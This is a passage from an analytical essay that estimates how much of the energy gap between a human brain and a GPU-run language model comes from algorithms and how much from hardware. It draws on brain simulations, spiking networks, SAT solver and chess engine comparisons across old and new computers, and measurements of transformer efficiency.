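LineShine sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, well within Carlsmith's estimated range for the brain. The agreement means little, because Feng and colleagues report neither how much brain activity the machine simulated each second nor how much power it drew. The simulation ran at about 1% of the nodes' theoretical peak of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Most of the work is finding synapses and passing messages. Messages averaged 357 bytes, but network links only approach full speed with packets of several thousand bytes, so the program has to bundle the messages.

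The model is also much simpler than a brain. Its synapses never change, because Feng and colleagues think there is too little evidence to set learning rules for a whole brain. The program doesn't store most of them either. Knight and Nowotny (2020), in *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity*, point out that a simulated synapse typically takes at least 32 bits, and at that rate 100 trillion synapses fill 400 terabytes. Feng and colleagues avoid this by regenerating a neuron's synapses from a random seed every time it fires. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use to 21.8% in their tests. The method works only because the model's synapses are random. A simulated writer would need synapses that hold what a person has learned, and a random seed can't reproduce those.

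Scaling up the benchmark model of a square millimetre of cortex still gives a rough energy figure for simple neurons. At 13 nJ each, Carlsmith's 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events a second would take between 130 kilowatts and 13 megawatts. The human cortex has up to 211,000 times as many neurons as the model, and that many copies would take 2.7 megawatts, not counting the long connections between them. Older estimates were higher. Stanford's *Programmable Neural Silicon* estimates that a computer executing one instruction per synaptic event would use 100 megawatts, and *Real-time million-synapse simulation of rat barrel cortex* cites an estimate of about 10 gigawatts for simulating the human cortex in real time on conventional supercomputers.

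Even 130 kilowatts is 1,300 times the 100 watts estimated by counting operations. At peak efficiency, the 13 nJ used per synaptic event would be enough for 130,000 FLOP, but Carlsmith allows at most 100. So less than a thousandth of the energy goes into the arithmetic that the operation count includes. In Schöfmann and colleagues' simulation, updating the neurons took the least time of the four phases. At each step, the average thread had 2.7 active synapses to process and the busiest had several times as many, and the chips have to synchronise before they go on. Using eight IPUs instead of four cut the speed from 22.7 to 15.6 times that of living tissue.

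### Fetching the weights

Cannell's 300-kilowatt estimate in *Brain Efficiency* covers only the energy used to move the weights from memory to the arithmetic units. He assumes that a brain-sized network takes up 10^15 bits, that the memory is about 3 centimetres away, and that moving a bit takes 10^-19 J per nanometre of wire. Three centimetres is 3 × 10^7 nanometres, so moving each bit takes 3 × 10^-12 J, and reading all the weights once takes 3,000 J.

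The weakest assumption is that the GPU reads every weight 100 times a second. It would have to if it simulated the brain like an ordinary neural network, which uses nearly every weight at every step, and took steps of a hundredth of a second. But at Cannell's own rate of one event per synapse every two seconds, a program that fetched only the weights of synapses that receive a spike would need 1.5 kilowatts to move them.

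Real simulators fetch only those weights, but they use far more energy than this. A program can store all of a neuron's synapses side by side, so that a spike triggers a single long read. The target neurons are scattered through memory, however, and the chip has to find and update each one. The program also has to store a target address and a delay for each synapse, which Cannell's estimate leaves out.

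Cannell thinks a brain avoids most of the transport because it keeps each weight in the synapse and sends only one value per neuron over long distances. A neuron has roughly 10,000 synapses, so this should cut transport by a factor of about 10,000. The IPUs work in much the same way, keeping the synapses beside the cores and sending only spikes. They used less than a fifth of the RTX 4090's energy per event, and part of that saving arises because the IPU figure covers only the chips. Keeping the weights next to the arithmetic helps, but on chips it has saved far less than Cannell's argument suggests.

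A GPU cluster could also spread the energy of moving weights across many users, as chatbot services do. If a thousand copies of the same brain used each weight when it arrived, 300 kilowatts would come to 300 watts per copy. But copies that had learned different things would need different weights, so they couldn't share them.

### How much of a neuron is algorithm?

All these figures depend on how closely the program has to imitate a brain. Senk and colleagues give the square-millimetre model as an example of how little detail may be enough. Giving every synapse within a group the group's average strength leaves the correlations between neurons unchanged. Equations for the average activity of each group, with no individual neurons, reproduce the main statistics of the whole network.

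However, the benchmark only checks that neurons fire at the right rates, with the right irregularity and correlations. It doesn't test whether the tissue can perform a task. If the tissue had learned a language, that knowledge would be in the individual synapses, which one can average without changing these statistics.

Some modellers simulate neurons in more detail. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, that ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku in 2025. The model divides each neuron into hundreds of interacting compartments, the institute's Anton Arkhipov told GeekWire. Simulating one second of activity took up to 32 seconds. Feng and colleagues cite an estimate of 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the simulation. If the machine sustained that rate for 32 seconds,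 each neuron took 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP per second of simulated activity, far above Carlsmith's budget of at most a million. At that rate, the human cortex's 16.3 billion neurons would need 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That would take 42 megawatts at a chip's peak efficiency, and simulations run far below that peak.

In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London asked how large an artificial network has to be to imitate a single neuron. They fed random input spikes to a detailed computer model of a large cortical neuron and trained networks to predict its output to the millisecond. This took a network five to eight layers deep, mostly because of NMDA receptors, which let more current through when the voltage around them is already raised. When they removed these receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

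If the brain's algorithm uses everything that such a neuron can do, a GPU has to run a small deep network for each neuron, and the energy needed is closer to that of the detailed simulations than that of the simple ones. The result doesn't establish that the algorithm uses all of these abilities. Beniaguev and colleagues imitated a simulated neuron instead of a living one, and they trained their network to copy its response to random input, which includes behaviour that the cell may never need in a working brain. There may also be more efficient programs than a deep network for doing the cell's job.

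*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of brain models, describes detailed spiking simulations as computationally heavy and recommends reduced models that include only the biology needed for the question under study. It adds that neither kind of model always needs more computation, since a small network of simple spiking neurons can need about as much as an elaborate reduced model.

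| What the chips have to do | Power for one human brain |
|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s at peak efficiency, ignoring memory | 100 W |
| Fetch the weights that spikes call for | 1.5 kW |
| Fetch every weight 100 times a second | 300 kW |
| Simulate simple spiking neurons on IPUs | 130 kW to 13 MW |
| Simulate detailed neurons, cortex only, at peak efficiency | 42 MW |

### Do spikes save energy on ordinary chips?

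An engineer might borrow one feature of the brain's algorithm without simulating a brain. Spiking neural networks do this by sending spikes, which are either 0 or 1, instead of numbers with many possible values. Multiplying by 0 or 1 needs no multiplier, so each arriving spike takes one addition.

Papers on spiking networks usually calculate the energy saving from operation counts. *Spiking Neural Network as Adaptive Event Stream Slicer* (2024) assumes 4.6 picojoules (pJ) for a multiply-accumulate and 0.9 pJ for an addition, both on the 45-nanometre chip process of the late 2000s. A spiking network runs for several time steps, and its number of additions is the ordinary network's number of multiply-accumulates times the number of steps times the fraction of neurons that fire in each step. With four steps and a fifth of the neurons firing in each, the spiking network does 0.8 additions for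 every multiply-accumulate, which take 0.72 pJ instead of 4.6 pJ, a sixfold saving. It saves energy as long as the number of steps times the firing fraction is below 5.1.

The calculation leaves out the energy for memory access, both to fetch the weights and to read and rewrite each neuron's voltage at each step. *Sign Gradient Descent-based Neuronal Dynamics* (2024) explains that it uses the same method because a hardware test was beyond its scope. Its improved neuron needs a second addition, which raises the estimate to 1.8 pJ per spike. *Multiplication-Free Parallelizable Spiking Neurons with Efficient Spatio-Temporal Dynamics* (2025), also working from operation counts, estimates that its neuron uses about one-ninth as much energy as a rival spiking design.

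The saving would probably disappear on a GPU. A GPU normally carries out a multiplication by zero like any other, so four time steps mean four full passes through the network. Multiplications also take less energy than they used to. At 10^13 FLOP per joule, a current chip uses 0.2 pJ for a whole 4-bit multiply-accumulate, less than a quarter of what these papers assume for an addition, although a new chip would also use less energy for additions.

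The assumed 0.9 pJ per spike may be too low. In the brain simulations, the IPUs used 13,000 pJ per spike delivered, and the V100 used 470,000. Spiking networks for machine learning are more regular and take far fewer steps, so they should use much less energy per spike than a simulated cortex. Confirming that would require measuring power at the socket, which none of these three papers did.

### A transformer made of neurons

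To estimate how much energy the chatbot's algorithm would use on neurons, we can start from the most favourable assumption, that one synaptic event does the work of one multiply-accumulate. The chatbot's page took at most 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, or 6 × 10^15 multiply-accumulates. Olin-Ammentorp's numbers for the brain imply 29 to 290 fJ per synaptic event, so the page would take between 170 and 1,700 J on neurons. The GPU used 1,224 J, so the two are about level.

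The fixed weights would be the easy part to implement in neurons. A cortical neuron has around 10,000 inputs, almost enough to combine all 12,288 numbers that represent each token in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Neurons generally either excite or inhibit all their targets, so a weight table with both positive and negative numbers would need extra cells. That might double the energy use, which is minor compared with the other problems.

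Precision is a bigger problem. A transformer's layers pass on numbers, and a neuron can signal a number by how often it fires. If the spikes come at random, a count of n spikes has a typical error of √n, so the relative error is 1/√n. To get within one part in 16, roughly 4-bit precision, the receiving neuron needs 256 spikes to get through. Synapses release transmitter for only one spike in five, so the sending neuron has to fire 1,280 times. The page then takes between 220,000 J and 2.2 million J. Cannell finds that the number of charges that must cross a synapse also grows with the square of the precision, and estimates that an 8-bit multiplication takes about 100,000 of them.

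This may be too pessimistic. Each neuron adds up thousands of inputs, and their random errors partly cancel. Real neurons may also use the exact timing of spikes, which carries more information than a count. A network trained for noisy neurons would probably need fewer spikes, but it would no longer be quite the same transformer.

Sending numbers as spikes is also slow. A neuron that fires four times a second needs 64 seconds to send 256 spikes. At that rate, a transformer with 100 layers would take almost two hours per token, and 37 days for the page. Representing each number with 256 neurons would shorten the wait per layer to a quarter of a second. But if every neuron in one group has to reach every neuron in the next, each weight needs 65,536 synapses, and a network with a trillion weights would need at least 65 times as many synapses as a brain has.

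The transformer also applies the same weights to every token. A chip can reuse one stored copy, but in a brain each weight sits in its own synapse, and no known mechanism copies it to another. A brain could instead send the tokens through the same tissue one after another. At a hundredth of a second per layer, each token would take a second, so 500 tokens would take about 8 minutes and use 10,000 J at 20 watts. That is about a quarter of what the writer's brain used, but each neuron would have time for at most a spike or two per layer.

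### Keeping the text in mind

Attention is even harder. For every token, each layer produces a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. To write the next token, the network multiplies the latest token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, turns the results into shares that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. Keys and values change with every text, so they can't be stored in permanent synapses.

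For each token, GPT-3 stores 12,288 numbers for keys and another 12,288 for values in each of its 96 layers, or about 2.4 million numbers in total. If one neuron held each number by firing steadily, a 500-token page would occupy 1.2 billion neurons, and about 36,000 tokens would occupy every neuron in the brain. Newer models store less per token, but their users give them much longer texts.

Comparing a query with a key means multiplying two changing signals, whereas a synapse multiplies a spike by a stored strength. A neuron could estimate the product of two signals by detecting when two inputs fire together, since the rate of coincidences grows with the product of their firing rates. But two neurons that each fire at random four times a second coincide to within 5 milliseconds only about once every six seconds, and comparing a single token with a thousand earlier ones takes more than a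 billion of these products.

Leo Kozachkov, Ksenia Kastanenka and Dmitry Krotov proposed a way around this in *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes* (2023). Astrocytes are star-shaped cells that wrap around synapses, and a single one can touch more than a million of them. They respond to nearby transmitter with waves of calcium, and can send signals that change how the synapses behave. In the proposed network, the text arrives one token at a time, and each synapse strengthens according to the product of the activity on its two sides, so the synapses store the text. The astrocyte adds up activity over the synapses it touches and uses the total to scale them so that the shares add up to one.

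The proposal weakens the claim that neurons can't do attention in principle, because synapses can hold a text without any neurons firing. Kozachkov and colleagues argue from mathematics and computer simulations, so we don't know whether any brain does this. Their paper also doesn't help estimate the energy, which depends on how many spikes it takes to write a token into the synapses accurately, how much energy each change uses, and how the tissue clears the old text for the next one. Speed could also be a problem, since calcium signals in astrocytes often last for seconds.

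### Multiplying by hand

So far the neurons have only had to approximate the arithmetic. To produce the same digits as the GPU, a transformer running on neurons would need exact multiplication, and the only proven way to get that from a human brain is to have a person do the calculation.

Suppose a person takes a minute to multiply two numbers by hand. The brain runs at 20 watts, so it uses 1,200 J. A chip with 45-nanometre transistors uses 4.6 pJ for a 32-bit multiplication and addition, so the person uses 260 trillion times as much energy. If we count only the 5% that mental effort adds to the brain's energy use, the person uses 60 J, which is 13 trillion times as much as the chip. The chatbot's page takes 6 × 10^15 multiplications. At a minute each, they would take a person 11 billion years and use 7 × 10^18 J at the brain's full 20 watts.

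During that minute, the person's brain has up to about 40,000 trillion synaptic events, by Olin-Ammentorp's numbers. If each synaptic event counts as a multiplication, the brain uses 29 fJ per multiplication, less than a hundredth of what the chip uses. If a multiplication has to produce an answer the person can write down, the brain uses about 40,000 trillion times more energy. While multiplying, it mostly reads digits, recalls tables and keeps track of carried numbers, none of which the chip's circuits need to do. A transformer run on neurons would use an amount of energy per multiplication somewhere between these two figures, depending on how exactly it had to follow the original.

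### One page in all four cells

This two-by-two table shows the energy each algorithm would use on each kind of hardware to write the page. The simulated brain has the same half hour as the writer.

| One page | On a GPU | On neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1,224 J | 170 J to 2.2 million J (7 × 10^18 J by hand) |
| Brain's algorithm | 180,000 J to 76 billion J | 36,000 J |

The energy needed to run the brain's algorithm on a GPU is better known than the energy for the other crossed case, although its range is wider if the hand calculation is left out of the other. Engineers have measured large parts of it, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about how much biological detail thinking needs, which neuroscientists can study. It is also fairly safe to say that the transformer uses less energy on a GPU than the brain's algorithm does. This holds even at the bottom of the range, and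 only a much shorter description of what the neurons compute would change it. But no simulated brain has ever written a page, so the figures cover only imitating brain tissue, and nobody knows whether any of these simulations could do the task.

Estimates of the energy neurons would need to run a transformer range from 170 J to 2.2 million J, depending on assumptions about spikes that nobody has tested. The low estimate is a two-hundredth of the energy neurons use for the brain's own algorithm and the high estimate is 60 times as much, so the range doesn't show which algorithm would use less energy on neurons.

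The Shapley average uses both crossed energies, so it carries the uncertainty in each. For a gap of 0.034, the algorithm's share ranges from −5.1 to −0.2 orders of magnitude, and the hardware's correspondingly from 3.6 to −1.3. Even with the person multiplying by hand excluded, the chip's hardware could be anywhere from about 4,000 times less efficient than the brain's to 19 times more efficient.

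## What happens when old and new algorithms are run on old and new machines?

Nobody can run the crossed cases for brains and chips, but an engineer can run a 1999 program and a 2019 program on computers from both years and measure all four combinations. Computer scientists have done all or part of this for logic problems, planning problems, chess and language models. They measured problems solved, time or amount of arithmetic rather than energy, but their results still give some idea of how strongly algorithms and hardware interact.

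### Logic problems on a 1999 computer

A satisfiability (SAT) problem is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. A SAT solver has to find values that make the whole formula true, or prove that there are none. Early solvers guessed one value at a time and backed up when they hit a contradiction. Since the late 1990s, most solvers have also worked out what caused the contradiction and added a rule to avoid repeating it.

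*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared three old solvers on a 2019 server with 3 GHz Intel Xeon chips against three new solvers on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III. It also tested the old solvers on the old computer and the new solvers on the new one. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer | Added by the new computer |
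|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 | 3 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 | 23 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 | 56 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 | 82 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 | 92 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 | 118 |
| Best old solver on each computer | 73 | 93 | 20 |
| Best new solver on each computer | 106 | 195 | 89 |

The last two rows use the best result in each cell, which comes from a different solver each time. With the old algorithms, the new computer solved 20 more problems than the old computer, and with the new algorithms it solved 89 more. Two decades of better algorithms added 33 solved problems on the old computer and 102 on the new one. Changing both added 122, which is 69 more than the sum of the separate gains from the old starting point (20 + 33 = 53). This 69 is the interaction term, expressed here as a difference instead of a ratio.

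Fichte and colleagues also pooled the solvers in each group, counting every problem that at least one of them solved. The new computer raised the old group's total from 87 problems to 124 and the new group's from 124 to 198. The old solvers on the new computer therefore tied with the new solvers on the old one at 124, and Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms have mattered at least as much as better hardware. Comparing those two results is enough to determine the Shapley split, which here gives algorithms and hardware half of the gain each, but not the interaction between them. If the gains had added up, the new solvers on the new computer would have solved 161 problems instead of 198, and the other two results would still have been tied.

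The best new solver solved all but five of the 200 problems on the new computer, so a harder set would probably have shown a larger gain. The set was designed so that difficulty roughly follows a bell curve, which allows a rough correction. On that curve, going from 73 to 93 problems is a step of about 0.26 standard deviations, and going from 106 to 195 is a step of about 1.9. The interaction therefore remains after the correction, although the second figure depends heavily on the five unsolved problems.

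The best solver also depends on the computer. On the new computer, the three new solvers rank in the reverse of their order on the old one, although they finish within seven problems of each other. MapleSat19 won the 2019 SAT Race, but on the 1999 computer it solved only four more problems than Grasp had, and 29 fewer than Glucose. Fichte and colleagues have no good explanation, but they suspect MapleSat19's data structures, its rules for restarting the search and its tuning for modern hardware.

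### Faster, or different?

Some of this interaction may come from counting solved problems instead of timing a fixed one. Suppose one method's running time doubles with each extra variable, while another's grows with the square of the number of variables. A computer that is 20 times faster cuts both methods' running times 20-fold on a given problem, so there is no interaction in running time. But within the 900-second limit, the faster computer lets the first method handle about four more variables and the second 4.5 times as many. Because the energy gap is defined for a fixed task, counts of solved problems may exaggerate the interaction that matters for it.

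Solvers written by the computer scientist Donald Knuth suggest that a better algorithm can turn extra speed into many more solved problems without being adapted to the hardware. He wrote them all in one style and without hardware tricks, so none is tuned to a modern chip. His simplest backtracking solver solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, while his solver that learns from contradictions solved 31 on the old computer and 98 on the new one.

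If the 2019 computer is just a faster version of the 1999 one, the old computer should match its counts when given proportionally more time. Any remaining difference would come from other hardware changes, such as larger caches, the small fast memories beside the processor. Fichte and colleagues gave both computers the same 900 seconds, so their counts can't separate the effect of speed from that of these other changes.

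The test rules also removed some of the biggest differences between the computers. They excluded solvers that split the work across many processor cores, because the old computer couldn't run them in parallel. They also limited memory to 512 megabytes, so the solvers couldn't use most of the new server's 128 gigabytes. Both computers ran modern operating systems, because the old ones were unavailable or did not support the new chips. The interaction might well have been larger if the new solvers could have used all of the new server's resources.

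Getting the old programs to run was still difficult. Fichte and colleagues compare the search for them to "digging through a burnt library". The source code of siege seems to be lost, and BerkMin, another strong solver from the period, would not run on any recent version of Linux.

### Planning problems

Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest mix of ingredients that meets a nutritional standard. In integer programming, some of the quantities have to be whole numbers, such as the number of planes an airline assigns to a route. This makes the problems much harder to solve.

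Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, estimate that computers became about 20 times faster at linear and integer programming over two decades. Better algorithms contributed a further factor of about 9 for linear programming and 50 for integer programming. According to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Koch and colleagues ran new solvers on old hardware and old solvers on new hardware, a design similar to the SAT contest's. But the total speed-ups of 180 and 1,000 are the products 20 × 9 and 20 × 50, so they contain no interaction term between hardware and algorithms.

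Koch and colleagues warn that the figures vary enormously between problems and considerably understate the progress in algorithms. New solvers finish many problems in seconds that the old ones can't solve in any reasonable time. Those problems have no old running time to compare with, and the old solver may not finish them even on a computer 20 times faster. An average over problems that both generations of solvers can finish leaves out the cases where the interaction between algorithm and hardware is probably largest. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives a total speed-up of three to six orders of magnitude in integer programming since the early 2000s.

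An earlier statistics paper, *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), multiplies much larger speedups. It reports that integer-programming software became 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015 on unchanged hardware, and that hardware became 570,000 times faster between 1993 and 2015. The product is a speedup of 450 billion. A problem that took one second in 2015 would then have taken the old software on the old computer about 14,000 years, so nobody can have measured the combined speedup. The multiplication is valid only if the old software would have gained as much from the new hardware as the new software did.

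The hardware factor is also doubtful. Koch and colleagues found a factor of only 20 over a nearly equal span, and the different dates can hardly explain the discrepancy. The larger figure probably measures how fast computers can do arithmetic, but a solver can use only part of that speed.

Holding the hardware fixed avoids some of these problems. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) shows that commercial integer-programming solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on a set of 1,892 problems, which is about 19 doublings, or a factor of roughly 700,000. The test stopped any search that ran too long, which made the older solvers look faster than they were. The results also fill in only the column of the table for the computer used in the test.

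Progress within that column was uneven. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes one release that was almost ten times faster than the one before, mainly because it added cutting planes, which are extra limits that rule out fractional answers but no whole-number ones.

Algorithms may also have improved unusually fast for SAT and integer programming. The computer vision paper summarises a 2013 survey by Katja Grace, which found that algorithmic gains in six fields were roughly 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains. In 2021, Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson looked at 113 textbook problems. According to *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026), algorithms for 30 to 43% of them had improved at least as fast as Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, but about half had barely improved. Later work found that around half of the problems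 already have algorithms whose running time grows as slowly with problem size as is mathematically possible, so nearly all future gains on those problems will have to come from hardware or better implementations.

### Two chess matches

Chess programs have a long history and a common scale, the Elo rating, calculated from game results. A player rated 400 points above another should score about ten points for each point the opponent scores. In 2021 Paul Christiano offered prizes of up to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate three sources of progress in chess: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers.

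His post, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposes two matches between an old program and a new one. In the first, the old program runs on the computer it was written for, and the new program gets less and less computation until the two play equally well. In the second, the new program runs on its own computer, and the old one gets more and more computation until it plays as well as the new one.

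In Christiano's hypothetical result, the new program beats the old one with 1% of the old computer's computing power, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new computer's computing power to compete. The new software is then 100 times more efficient at the old standard of play and 10,000 times more efficient at the new standard. The first figure measures progress on the task the old program's developers were working on. The second also includes the benefit of adapting the software to bigger computers. Typical estimates of software progress lie between the two and depend on which computer the researcher uses.

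Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, had already tried something close to the first match. *Measuring hardware overhang* tests Stockfish 8, a strong modern chess program, while limiting how many positions it may examine, to imitate slower computers. Stockfish reached the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion, with about the power of a 1994 desktop PC. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, had 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. Hippke estimates that modern software reduces the computation needed by two to three orders of magnitude. This advantage shrinks on still slower machines, where no algorithm can do much. The test kept memory constant, which Hippke notes may be unrealistic for very old computers.

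The reverse test was harder to run. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* matched Stockfish 14 against Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, on the same modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the match couldn't measure how much better it was. Hippke then compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed 32 times the computation to match the newer one, while a good desktop processor had become about 8 times faster in those eight years. The software gain was therefore equivalent to five doublings of computation, and the hardware gain to about three.

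Giving the old version 8 times the computation raised its rating by 189 points. The two versions are 379 points apart on one rating list and 631 apart in the Stockfish team's own tests. Hardware therefore accounts for 50% of the progress by the rating list and 30% by the team's tests. Hippke prefers not to rely on the team's tests, because playing a program against its own earlier versions exaggerates the difference.

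These shares would also change with the speed of the computers. Hippke estimates that doubling the computation adds about 300 Elo points on a very slow machine but about 30 on a machine some ten doublings faster. The same eightfold speed-up would therefore account for a much larger share of the improvement if the machines compared were slower.

Programs that use neural networks are even harder to place in the table. Leela Chess Zero needs about twice the computation of Stockfish 8 to reach the same level on a 200 MHz Pentium, and Hippke found that it is less suited to slow machines, especially without a GPU. A commenter on Christiano's post gave the example of the Go program KataGo, which plays better on a single processor core, evaluating its network only once per move, than older programs do on whole clusters. But KataGo learned its network from games it played against itself on far more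 powerful computers, so running it on an old computer also uses the results of that earlier computation. Christiano wanted to exclude such knowledge when producing it had taken more computation than was available to the old program's developers.

### Language models and the size of the budget

Researchers who study language models usually measure software progress by the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new algorithm cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance. If the old method takes three times as many FLOP as the new one to train an equally good model, the gain is 3. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes gains that are the same at every compute budget from gains that change with the budget. Researchers can measure a constant gain with one small experiment, but they need experiments of many sizes to measure one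 that changes.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, measures how the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers changes with the computing budget. The team trained both kinds of model at various sizes on the same web text and fitted a curve to each. They measured performance by the loss, which shows how badly a model predicts the next token, minus 1.9, their estimate of the part that no model can remove. The transformer needed 7.9 times fewer FLOP than the LSTM to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times fewer to bring it down to 2.5. Extending the curves to the computing budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a factor of about 77.

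The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with training compute because its loss falls faster. Its remaining loss is proportional to C^−0.093, where C is the number of FLOP used in training, and the LSTM's is proportional to C^−0.067. To match a transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, by about 2.4. Between the two targets, the transformer's compute grows about 27-fold and its advantage 3.7-fold, as the formula predicts.

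The experiments were small, with models of up to 29 million weights, so the larger gains depend on extending the curves far beyond the data. Gundlach and colleagues put the total algorithmic gain between 2012 and 2023 at 3,360. If the difference between the two exponents were up to a quarter larger or smaller, and the curves still agreed with the experiments at 10^16 FLOP, the total would be between 485 and 35,860. Better settings for large LSTMs would shrink the gap, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found the best ones, since researchers spent years learning how to scale up transformers.

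The apparent rate of progress also depends on which older algorithm one measures from. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that all use a mixture of experts. The algorithms seem to improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. The algorithms don't improve at all against ordinary transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues treat the mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought disputes the constant, citing two studies that both found the gain grows with the compute budget. One estimated a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a twentyfold gain at 10^20.

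Whether software progress was faster than hardware progress depended on the size of the model. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. AlexNet's performance is a fixed and by now modest target, so this is Christiano's first match. Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold for language models between 2012 and 2023, while budgets grew enormously. At a small budget of 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues think algorithmic progress could be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give in ten years.

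Improvements to the algorithm also interact with each other. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gain from each improvement in a modern transformer by undoing one at a time. The product of these gains implies that the transformer should need 21.7 times fewer FLOP than the LSTM at the easier target, but in a direct comparison it needed only 7.9 times fewer. The separate gains from four changes made since 2017 multiply to 3.55, but the four changes together gave a gain of 1.33.

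They compare this to putting the engine of a Ford Model T into a modern car, which would probably run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together. Testing improvements one by one overstates how much each contributes. The size of the effect is uncertain because the 1.33 comes from fitted curves, while individual training runs gave 2.7, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55.

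All these experiments vary the amount of computation, but not its kind. Gundlach and colleagues ran the final ones on eight V100 GPUs and counted FLOP, which treats an LSTM's FLOP as equal to a transformer's. On a GPU, they take different amounts of time and energy because a transformer in training can process all the tokens of a text at once, which keeps more of the chip busy. The transformer's advantage on a GPU is therefore probably larger in joules than in FLOP, and this gap would be smaller on a processor that executes one instruction after another. Gundlach and colleagues make a related point about Flash Attention, a way of computing attention that saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain misses these interactions between algorithm and hardware, which matter when comparing a chip with a brain.

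### From old chips to brains

The SAT solver tests came closer to comparing different hardware, but a Pentium III and a Xeon are similar enough that the Xeon can run programs written for the Pentium. Linear programming offers a bigger change, because developers have begun to move it from ordinary processors to GPUs. The traditional methods solve large systems of equations in many dependent steps, which are hard to run in parallel. *cuPDLPx* (2025) describes a GPU solver that uses a different type of method, which mainly multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers over and over. Such methods were long unattractive because they need many more steps to reach an accurate answer, but each step suits a GPU well, so changing the kind of machine can make a previously unpromising algorithm worth using.

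A GPU differs from living tissue far more than old and new digital machines differ from each other. Estimates of the interaction term for one written page range from 0.7 to about 4 billion. In the digital experiments, the interaction, as a ratio, is only 1.1 for the pooled SAT solvers, 1.4 for the best solver in each cell, and about 10 for the transformer's advantage over the LSTM between the small experiments and the budgets of 2017. These results can't narrow the range for brains, because they all come from machines that can run each other's programs, which for practical purposes brains and GPUs can't.

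The direction of the interaction is more likely to carry over to brains and chips. Programmers test new solvers on new computers and keep the ones that run well, so the solvers come to fit those computers. Similarly, the brain's algorithm evolved only on neurons, and engineers chose the transformer partly because it runs well on GPUs. Each algorithm should therefore do relatively better on its own hardware, which would make the interaction term greater than 1. This is a reason to doubt the most favourable estimate for a transformer on neurons, 170 J per page, which assumes that the transformer would lose almost no efficiency in the move from GPUs.

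An algorithm can be enough of an improvement to win on hardware it wasn't designed for. On the old computer, the best new SAT solver solved 106 problems and the best old one solved 73, although the old solvers came from that computer's era. In principle, the transformer could likewise beat the brain's algorithm on neurons, or the brain's algorithm could beat the transformer on a GPU if someone found a way to write it without imitating every cell.

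## Which ways of splitting the gap answer a real question?

Some ways of splitting the energy gap avoid the crossed cases. Three questions help to judge a split: whether the answer depends on which change comes first, whether anyone can observe or at least put limits on its terms, and whether each term corresponds to something a person could do, such as buying a chip or rewriting a program. The Shapley average doesn't depend on the order, but it depends on both crossed energies, and nobody can carry out the average of two routes.

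### The same program on another chip

A company considering replacing the GPUs that run its language model can run the model on the old and new chips, measure the energy each uses with a power meter, and divide one figure by the other. Only the chip changes, so there is no need to choose whether to change the algorithm or the hardware first. The ratio can help the company decide whether to switch.

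The ratio holds only for one program under one load. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) compares the power that several companies' chips draw while running Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta. Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs idle at about 20% of their rated power, but a machine from Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a dinner plate, idles at 80%. The Cerebras machine uses as much energy per token as a cluster of 32 Nvidia H100s when it is busy 34% of the time. Choosing Cerebras would presumably save energy for a service with steadier traffic, but not for one with long quiet periods.

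The speed users expect can also reverse the ranking. In *TokenJoule*, Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a model that counts every operation and every byte a chip moves, then multiplies each count by the energy per operation or byte. Its predictions for Nvidia's A100 were within 3 to 7% of measured energy on average. They used it to compare kinds of memory for serving a large model. When each user received more than 20 tokens a second, memory beside the processor in the same package gave 12 to 15% more tokens per joule than ordinary graphics memory. At lower speeds, graphics memory gave up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule, although it uses 1.4 times as much energy per bit. Graphics memory has room for more users' data, so the chip can handle more requests together.

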